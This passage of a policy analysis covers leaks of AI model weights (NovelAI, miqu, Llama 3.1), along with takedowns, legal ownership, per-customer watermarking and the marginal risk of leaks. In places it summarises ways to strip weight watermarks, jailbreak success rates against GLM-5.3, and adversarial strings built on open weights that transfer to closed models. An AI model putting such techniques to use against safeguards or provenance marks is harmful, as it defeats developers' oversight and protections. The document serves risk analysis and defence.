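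The Hugging Face notice is one of four dated 2022 in the site's public list, *takedown-notices*. Whatever it targeted, it did not permanently remove Linaqruf's copy of Anything V3.

The GitHub notice is the best documented takedown. Anlatan wrote that the repository contained copied company code and that its front page linked to the leaked files. It was the second time the company had caught this user. GitHub treats each copy of a repository as a separate project, so Anlatan had to list all 23 copies. Sixteen copies had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven had "ImageAI". The owner had probably renamed the project, perhaps to make it harder to find.

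Removing these repositories would have taken down the code and the links but not the linked files, because a torrent has no central host that could delete them for everyone. The Google notices came five weeks after the breach, when Anything V3 was already circulating. The notices may have made the original files harder for casual users to find, but there is no sign that they slowed people making derivatives.

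Other people tried to use the notices more widely. In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use?*, a user called ryuuusyutumodelleaked quoted the complaint to Google in the title of a thread on the page for the OrangeMix models. The page's owner closed the thread. The complaint concerned Colab notebooks, and only the copyright owner or its agent can send a valid DMCA notice.

### Mistral leaves miqu online

Mistral is not known to have sent a takedown notice about miqu. Mensch's only public request to the uploader was his light-hearted suggestion about attribution, and the original upload stayed on Hugging Face.

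Users in *Ethical issue(s)* joked about the model but also argued seriously over whether to remove it. One user who wanted it removed proposed giving the uploader a deadline to explain where it came from, arguing that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing models on Hugging Face. Opponents replied that Mistral did not seem to mind and that Hugging Face should ask the company before acting. One said that people could learn by taking the model apart, and that removal was pointless once so many people had it.

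The fear about precedent did not come true for Mistral, which published the larger Mixtral 8x22B less than three months later. Other companies may have become more careful about sharing models privately with customers, but outsiders would not see that. Another user claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. Nobody offered evidence, and Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers before it leaked.

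Mistral has not explained why it did so little. The model was old and compressed, many of the people running it were also enthusiastic users of the company's open models, and a takedown would have drawn more attention to the leak. Mistral's legal position was also uncertain.

### Does anyone own the copyright in weights?

A DMCA takedown notice depends on copyright. Anlatan clearly had a claim to the code its programmers had written, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright protects creative expression, while weights can be seen as a purely functional set of instructions for turning an input into an output. US copyright also requires a human author, and the individual numbers are set by training software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance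 of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, relying partly on Henderson and Lemley, but notes that there is still no settled precedent.

Developers can argue that they are the authors of a model's weights because they choose the data, the architecture and the training settings. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post about EU law, accepts that this high-level control might be enough for authorship. It considers the functional nature of weights a harder problem, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by a technical function is not original.

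The same post suggests that European developers might also use the EU's separate right for database makers, which lasts 15 years and requires no creativity, only a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold this right, so Mistral might qualify but Anlatan, a US company, would not. If the right applied, it could also cover derivatives that reuse a substantial part of the weights.

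But the Court of Justice has ruled that the investment must go into collecting material that already exists, not into creating it, and training seems to create the weights. The post argues that training organises information already present in the data, which is arguable but stretches the usual meaning of a database. Mistral would also have to separate its own investment from Meta's, since it started with Llama 2. The post cites no ruling that applies the database right to model weights.

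Artists and writers may have a stronger copyright claim over some weight files than the developer does. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, downloading the weights makes another copy. On that theory, someone who downloaded NovelAI's model could infringe the rights of an artist whose picture the model had memorised, even if Anlatan held no copyright in the file. Courts have not settled this. The UK High Court did not treat Stable Diffusion's weights as an infringing copy in a case brought by Getty Images, according to AIMultiple, but that ruling does not bind US courts.

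### Trade secrets and licences

Trade-secret law fits weights better than copyright law because it doesn't require an author. In the United States, information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable partly because others don't have it. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise of confidentiality. Anyone else who obtains it may be liable if they know, or should know, that it was stolen.

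Trade secret claims are difficult after a leak because the information has to be secret. Once it becomes generally known, the owner can still seek damages from the person who leaked it, but usually cannot stop the public from using it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against republishing a program for unlocking DVDs because the code had spread so widely. The court said, however, that a brief or obscure posting would not necessarily end the secrecy.

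By that reasoning, Anlatan could pursue the intruder and Mistral could pursue the customer or its employee, but neither company would have much of a claim against someone who downloaded the model a year later. Mistral's case might be weaker because Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly". Sharing a secret under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves its legal protection, but Mensch did not describe the terms of distribution. The owners of the weights exposed at Fireworks are in a better position as long as nobody publishes the files.

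A leaked file also comes without a valid licence. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of use can bind only people who deal with the company, and someone who downloads a torrent has not agreed to them. Even where there is a contract, courts in some US jurisdictions will not enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its model terms, though some had suspended accounts.

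In practice, these rules restrain companies much more than anonymous hobbyists. A developer can identify a company and sue it for money. The company's customers and investors may ask where its model came from, and it may already have signed a contract with the developer. If it knowingly builds a product on stolen weights, it risks an expensive lawsuit even if it would eventually win. A hobbyist making pictures at home faces little risk, because finding that person would cost more than the case is worth.

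Websites can make users click to accept a licence and share their contact details before they download a model. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that such agreements are generally stronger than terms posted on a page. They add that users must give a name to contest a DMCA notice, which may deter them. A notice can therefore work even if the claim behind it is doubtful.

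Sites can also act without a court ruling. Hugging Face's rules let it remove a model that breaks an applicable licence. In 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale, it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the licence of the software behind the model banned political use. The same rules would have let it remove miqu. GitHub, by contrast, once restored a video-downloading program after lawyers advised that the music industry's complaint was wrong.

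### Marking each customer's copy

A developer that cannot recall a leaked model may still be able to find out who leaked it. If the developer hid a different mark in each customer's copy, it can read the mark in the leaked file and look up which customer received that copy.

Uchida and colleagues described one of the best-known ways of doing this in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The developer picks a group of weights and a secret list of random numbers for each bit of the mark. To read a bit, it multiplies each weight by the matching secret number and adds up the results:

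*s = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ*

If *s* is positive, the bit is 1; otherwise it is 0. To write the mark, the developer adds a penalty during training whenever a bit has the wrong value. Large networks have many nearly equivalent settings of their weights, so training can usually satisfy this extra condition with little effect on performance. To mark each customer's copy, the developer could briefly fine-tune the finished model with a different string of bits for each customer.

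The table shows one bit with four invented weights and the secret numbers 1, 1, 1 and −1. Real watermarks use many more weights per bit.

| Version | Weights | *s* | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | 0.31, −0.12, 0.05, −0.48 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Marked model at 5 bits per weight | 0.320, −0.128, 0.064, −0.480 | 0.736 | 1 |
| Marked model at 3 bits per weight | 0.32, −0.16, 0, −0.48 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Unmarked model | 0.11, −0.20, 0.03, 0.10 | −0.16 | 0 |
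| Merge of 50% marked, 50% unmarked | 0.21, −0.16, 0.04, −0.19 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Merge of 10% marked, 90% unmarked | 0.130, −0.192, 0.032, 0.042 | −0.072 | 0 |

Quantization usually does little damage to the watermark, because the rounding errors are small and partly cancel out in the sum. Dequantization does no further harm. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes most weights only slightly. Uchida and colleagues found that their mark survived fine-tuning and remained complete after they set 65% of the weights to zero. They tested small image-recognition networks, so the result may not carry over fully to a model the size of miqu. A LoRA affects the mark only if someone merges it into the original weights.

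Merging is more of a threat. Averaging models' weights also averages their values of *s* in the same proportions, so the mark fades as the marked model's share falls. In the example, the bit flips when that share drops below about 18%. Stacking layers, as wolfram did to enlarge miqu, leaves the mark intact in every copied layer, but the developer has to work out where those layers went.

The developer does not need to recover every bit. Suppose that each customer has a random 64-bit mark and the leaked file matches one customer's mark in 58 places. The chance that an unrelated file would match that mark at least as well is about one in 220 billion. With 20 customers, the chance of a false match with any of them is about one in 11 billion.

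Someone who wants to remove the mark has better options than ordinary fine-tuning. They could shuffle the units inside each layer to scramble the order of the weights, but the developer could probably undo this by matching units, as Zhu and colleagues did with miqu. Two customers could also average their copies. Bits that are the same in both marks would survive, but the rest might identify nobody or an innocent third customer. Specially designed codes make averaging less effective but require longer marks.

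Even a perfect watermark identifies only the copy that leaked. If ten employees had access to the file, or an intruder took it from the customer, the developer would still have to investigate who leaked it.

Mistral has not disclosed its watermarking method. Mensch said only that the leaked copy was watermarked, not whether the mark was in the weights or in the model's answers, or whether each customer had a different one. A per-customer mark would explain how Mistral knew that a customer's employee was responsible, but Mistral could also have learned this from an internal inquiry or a confession.

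Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*, cite NovelAI as an example of how developers lose practical control after a leak. They find that researchers have worked much more on proving ownership after a theft than on making stolen models useless. One way to make them useless is model locking, in which developers train a model to produce poor results without a secret key. This might have helped NovelAI if the intruder had not also found the key. It would have helped Mistral less, because a customer needs the key to use the model, and one of the customer's employees could leak both.

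### NovelAI publishes the leaked model

According to the file history of *nai-anime-v1-full*, NovelAI uploaded the first generation of its anime model to Hugging Face on 20 August 2024. This was more than 22 months after the breach. NovelAI called the model "our oldest anime model" and offered the weights for research and personal use. The download contains the U-Net and the decoder, and users can take the remaining parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

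Stable Diffusion's own licence and a Creative Commons licence both apply. The Creative Commons licence requires credit, prohibits commercial use and obliges anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms.

The release made little practical difference to people who already had the leaked file. Their pictures looked the same as before, but they could now get a licensed copy from a known publisher in the safer safetensors format. They might argue that the licence also covers their old file if the weights are identical, since a Creative Commons licence generally applies to a work and not to a particular download. The licence would not cover the leaked training code or the Curated version of the model, which was not part of this release.

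The release did not clear up the status of derivatives either. Linaqruf had labelled Anything V3 with only Stable Diffusion's licence, which allows commercial use, although NovelAI's terms do not. If copyright does not cover weights, NovelAI may be unable to enforce its terms against people who never agreed to them. A company that wants to sell pictures still has no clear permission to use Anything V3. Researchers probably benefited most from the release, because they could now compare other models with NovelAI's without handling stolen files.

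NovelAI later published its second model, V2, under the same two licences. It described V2 as "more capable" and based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. V2 can make images of 832 × 1,216 pixels, about 2.6 times as many pixels as the largest images used to train V1. V2 is not known to have leaked, so this release gave hobbyists a model they did not already have.

By then, though, both models were old. Animagine XL 3.1 came out months before the V1 release, and Park and colleagues described Illustrious a month after it. The official release therefore does not shorten the estimated lead time of 3 to 17 months. The release also attracted little attention. At one point the page for NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* had 58 likes, while Linaqruf's copy of Anything V3 had 704 in October 2024.

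## Whether these leaks changed who could use what

Hobbyists had been using the leaked copy of NovelAI's first anime model for almost two years when NovelAI officially published it. It is less clear whether the copy let them do anything they could not have done otherwise, and the answer differs from leak to leak. For the three models that leaked before a planned release, the lead time in the table ends with the official release.

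| Case | Lead time | Rank at the time | Form of the files | Methods leaked too? | Derivatives | Did the files become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | 3 to 17 months | Best at anime, behind the leaders overall | Complete checkpoints | Yes, with the training code | Number unknown; Anything V3 still online in July 2026 | Yes |
| Miqu, 2024 | A few days to 3 months, depending on use | Among the best downloadable models, behind GPT-4 | Quantized only | No | 102 listed for the main conversion; one still for rent in August 2026 | Yes |
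| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | About 5 days | Behind DALL-E 2 | Complete weights | Code already public | None known from before the release | Yes |
| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | At least 2 days, or 19 to version 1.0 | Not established | Complete weights | None known | None known from before the release | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | About 1 day | Level with GPT-4o | Apparently complete, at 16 bits | None known | None known from before the release | Yes |
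| Fireworks, 2026 | None so far | Unknown | "Incomplete" weights | Unknown | None known | No sign of it |
| Mistral, 2026 | None so far | No model known to be involved | Code and training data | Yes | None known | Unclear |

### Why the leaks may have changed little

People have little reason to use a leaked model when an equally capable one is openly released, and open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025. It put the gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capability score, which it compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

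Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by a similar amount, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. The length of tasks that closed models could finish doubled every 5.5 months, so at any given time they could finish tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could.

Some open models released in 2026 came close to the best models available. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights later that month. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, can do many of the tasks that people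 pay Anthropic for. They also write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but if it is roughly right, R1's benchmark scores made it look closer to the closed models than it was in practice.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's gap as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. The gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

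The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so release-day figures show open developers' gap at its smallest. K3's gap would have grown to about 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro came out if no other open-weight model had been released in between.

Other tests produce longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

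Subtracting the age of the leaked capability from these gaps gives a rough forecast for a leak that happened now.

| Use | Gap | Expected lead if closed models got there 3 months before the leak | Expected lead if they got there 6 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| General ability (CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
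| Cyber capabilities (Barry) | 6–7 months | 3–4 months | 0–1 month |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| General ability on a home computer (Epoch AI) | Up to 12 months | Up to 9 months | Up to 6 months |

The last row uses a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. This row may be the most relevant to hobbyists, because they cannot easily run the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.5 TB, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even at only a little over 4 bits per weight, the files would fill the memory of 63 gaming cards with 24 GB each.

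Businesses probably gained even less from the leaks than hobbyists did. A company that builds on a leaked model takes a legal risk, which it can usually avoid by using a good open-weight model instead. Kimi K3's licence, for example, leaves internal use unrestricted. Companies need a separate agreement only if they offer the model itself as a service and earn more than $20 million a year, although very large commercial users must also display the model's name.

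Little direct evidence shows how companies treated the leaked models. Puter was renting out Midnight Miqu in 2026, so the legal risk did not deter everyone. Some users ignore licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

NovelAI and Mistral both stayed in business and launched new models after the leaks, but outsiders cannot tell how many paying customers switched to the free leaked copies.

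### Why they may have changed more

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights, and that products built on the model inherit its faults. Seger and colleagues add that malicious users have a reason to avoid the corrected version. After a leak, there may be no corrected version. Being unable to fix leaked copies matters less as a model ages. Copies of NovelAI's first model may survive for decades, but few people will need them when better anime models are free.

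A leaked model can stay useful much longer in a niche where nobody publishes an alternative. Suppose a company trained a model to read a rare type of medical scan, using hospital records that no one else can obtain. If the weights leaked, the model could keep its lead for years, unless general models became good enough to replace it.

Cheap fine-tuning can also extend a leaked model's lead, because open developers then have to match its best derivative rather than just the leaked file. For miqu, the extension was at most four weeks, the time between the releases of Command R and Command R+. It was probably longer for NovelAI's model, since people were still comparing new anime models with Anything V3 in 2023.

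A leaked model also runs without the provider's filters, logs and account bans. With image models, the harm can be serious. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The report does not separate out models descended from leaks, so this is evidence about the danger of uncontrolled copies in general.

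Official releases can have weak safeguards too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from the comparison. But government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Where people can legally download such models, a leaked model of similar ability gives them little extra freedom.

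Leaked weights may also help people attack the developer's other models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4. Such attacks may transfer even better between closely related models. If miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium, attackers could have developed attacks on their own computers before trying them on the paid service, though there is no public sign that anyone did. Lead time would not measure this kind of harm, because a rival's open-weight model could be just as capable without sharing the same weaknesses.

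### How often weights leak

In 2023, after the LLaMA leak, Seger and colleagues predicted that weight leaks would be "frequent". They reasoned that weights come in fairly small files, usually under 256 GB, which people can share easily and without leaving a trace.

This prediction has little support so far. Four of the six best-documented leaks (Stable Diffusion, NovelAI, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9) happened within about eleven months, ending in July 2023. The other two, miqu and Llama 3.1, came in 2024, and Llama 3.1 leaked a day before Meta released it. Seger and colleagues did not say how many leaks would count as frequent, but two in more than three years is few given how many closed models companies trained in that time.

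Their reasoning about files was only partly right. Miqu's largest file was under 50 GB, but Llama 3.1 leaked at about 820 GB. At 100 megabits per second, 256 GB takes about six hours to download and Kimi K3's 1.5 TB takes about 33 hours, which is inconvenient but would not stop a determined person. The miqu leak was also traceable, since Mistral connected it with a customer's employee.

Small files make leaking easy, but someone with access also needs a reason to do it. Good open-weight models may have weakened that reason, because posting a model that is worse than a free one brings little recognition. Developers may also guard their weights better than they did in 2022. There may also have been more thefts than are publicly known, because a thief who does not publish the files may go unnoticed.

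### Marginal risk

A simple formula captures the marginal risk of a leak, or the harm it adds beyond what people could already do:

*added harm = (h₁ − h₀) × T*

where *h₁* is the harm per month with the leak, *h₀* is the harm per month without it, and *T* is the number of months until people could have got something equally useful elsewhere.

Suppose that people would make 900 harmful pictures a month with existing tools but make 1,000 a month after a leak, and that an equally capable open-weight model is released ten months later. The leak adds 100 pictures a month, or 1,000 in total. If people made 600 of each month's pictures with the leaked model, counting all of those would give 6,000, but most would have been made anyway with other tools.

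Nobody has the data to fill in the formula for NovelAI or miqu, but an analyst can still follow the same steps to make a rough judgment about one harm at a time.

| Step | NovelAI: explicit anime drawings | Miqu: fraudulent messages |
|---|---|---|
| What people could already use | Stable Diffusion 1.4, Waifu Diffusion 1.3 and NovelAI's own service, from $10 a month | Mixtral 8x7B and many fine-tunes of Llama 2 |
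| What the leak added | Better drawings, no fee or account, and freedom to fine-tune | Somewhat better writing |
| How long the advantage lasted | 3 to 17 months | About 6 weeks |
| What users needed | A suitable graphics card | Two gaming graphics cards or a high-end Mac |
| Likely added harm | Moderate | Close to zero |

The NovelAI leak probably did little to help people make fake photographs of real people, because Stable Diffusion was already public and was better suited to the task. But it may have had a large effect on artists who drew anime portraits for a living. Zhang and colleagues' study found much lower prices and many more orders after the leak, although its results also include the effect of other anime generators.

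The same comparison applies to the benefits. For at least three months, anime fans could make free pictures that no open-weight model could match. People who wrote fiction with miqu had a similar advantage for six to ten weeks.

The two cases had different outcomes partly because large companies were making the alternatives to miqu, but the age of the leaked capability also mattered. GPT-4 had been better than miqu since March 2023, more than ten months before the leak. After the leak, open models still needed time to reach miqu's level, so they got there about 11 to 13 months after closed models. This is consistent with a 2024 Epoch AI estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, of a 5 to 22 month gap depending on the task.

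NovelAI's model was only days old when it leaked, so the two gaps may have been about equally long, with most of miqu's having passed before it leaked. If a model as good as miqu had leaked in March 2023, it would probably have led open-weight models by about a year.

Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. NovelAI's leak looks modest partly because Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion six weeks earlier. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable by itself. If ten successive releases or leaks each raised some risk by 3%, the total increase would be 1.03¹⁰ − 1, or about 34%. A judgment about one leak can therefore be correct and still leave out most of the change over several years.

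### What the known cases leave out

The public usually learns about a leak because someone posts the files and other people want them. Anime and storytelling models attract thousands of users who test the files, argue about them and work out where they came from. Someone who steals a model for spying or crime has good reason to keep quiet. The known cases therefore overrepresent popular models and underrepresent private thefts.

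Private thefts could easily outnumber public leaks without anyone noticing. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of public leaks come to light but only 10% of private thefts do. Six known leaks and one known theft would then imply about seven leaks and ten thefts in total. Leaks that nobody cared about are also easy to miss, so the average leak probably matters less than NovelAI's did.

Demand for anime or fiction is also weak evidence about dangerous skills. A model can be near the top overall and far behind in one dangerous skill, as Kimi K3 was in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best models reached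 step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

The size of the gap also depends on the type of test. On 70 narrower cyber tasks, UK AISI had found that an older open model, GLM-5.2, was comparable to closed models released four months earlier. But GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 in the joint tests. Long attacks may reveal larger differences between models than short tasks do, and closed models had also improved by then.

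Leaking a model a few months before similar ones are available can do far more harm if the model builds exploits than if it generates anime images. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models, a head start of about five months. A leak in the first week would have eliminated most of that head start.

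A model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was months behind in cyber capabilities, but Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Seger and colleagues write about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones for this reason. After the frontier moves on, an older model can still do as much harm as before, unless defences have improved.

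Short lead times also depend on companies continuing to publish their weights. On 3 December 2026 the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the gap would have been almost twice as long.

Companies sometimes change their minds about publishing weights. Meta and Alibaba released some of the models that caught up with miqu in 2024, but Epoch AI's data list two 2026 models, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an online service. But Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

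### When a future leak would matter more

The leak of a below-frontier model would matter most if the model were the best in its niche and open developers were far behind. It might even be better than anything on sale, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a given score with private models before public ones. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by seven months in some use, and the leaked model was two months ahead of every product, its expected lead over open-weight models would be nine months.

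Careful open developers could unintentionally create such a niche. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. If every open developer left out detailed material on dangerous viruses, a leaked model trained on that material could have no open-weight equal in the subject for years, even if open models overtook it in everything else.

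Such a model would not have to be large or good at conversation. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that people could repurpose ordinary drug-discovery tools to help design chemical weapons. A small model would also run on far more computers than Kimi K3 does. Complete 16-bit weights and training code would make it easier to adapt than miqu was. If the developer was still selling a closely related model, attackers could use the leaked copy to look for weaknesses in that model too.
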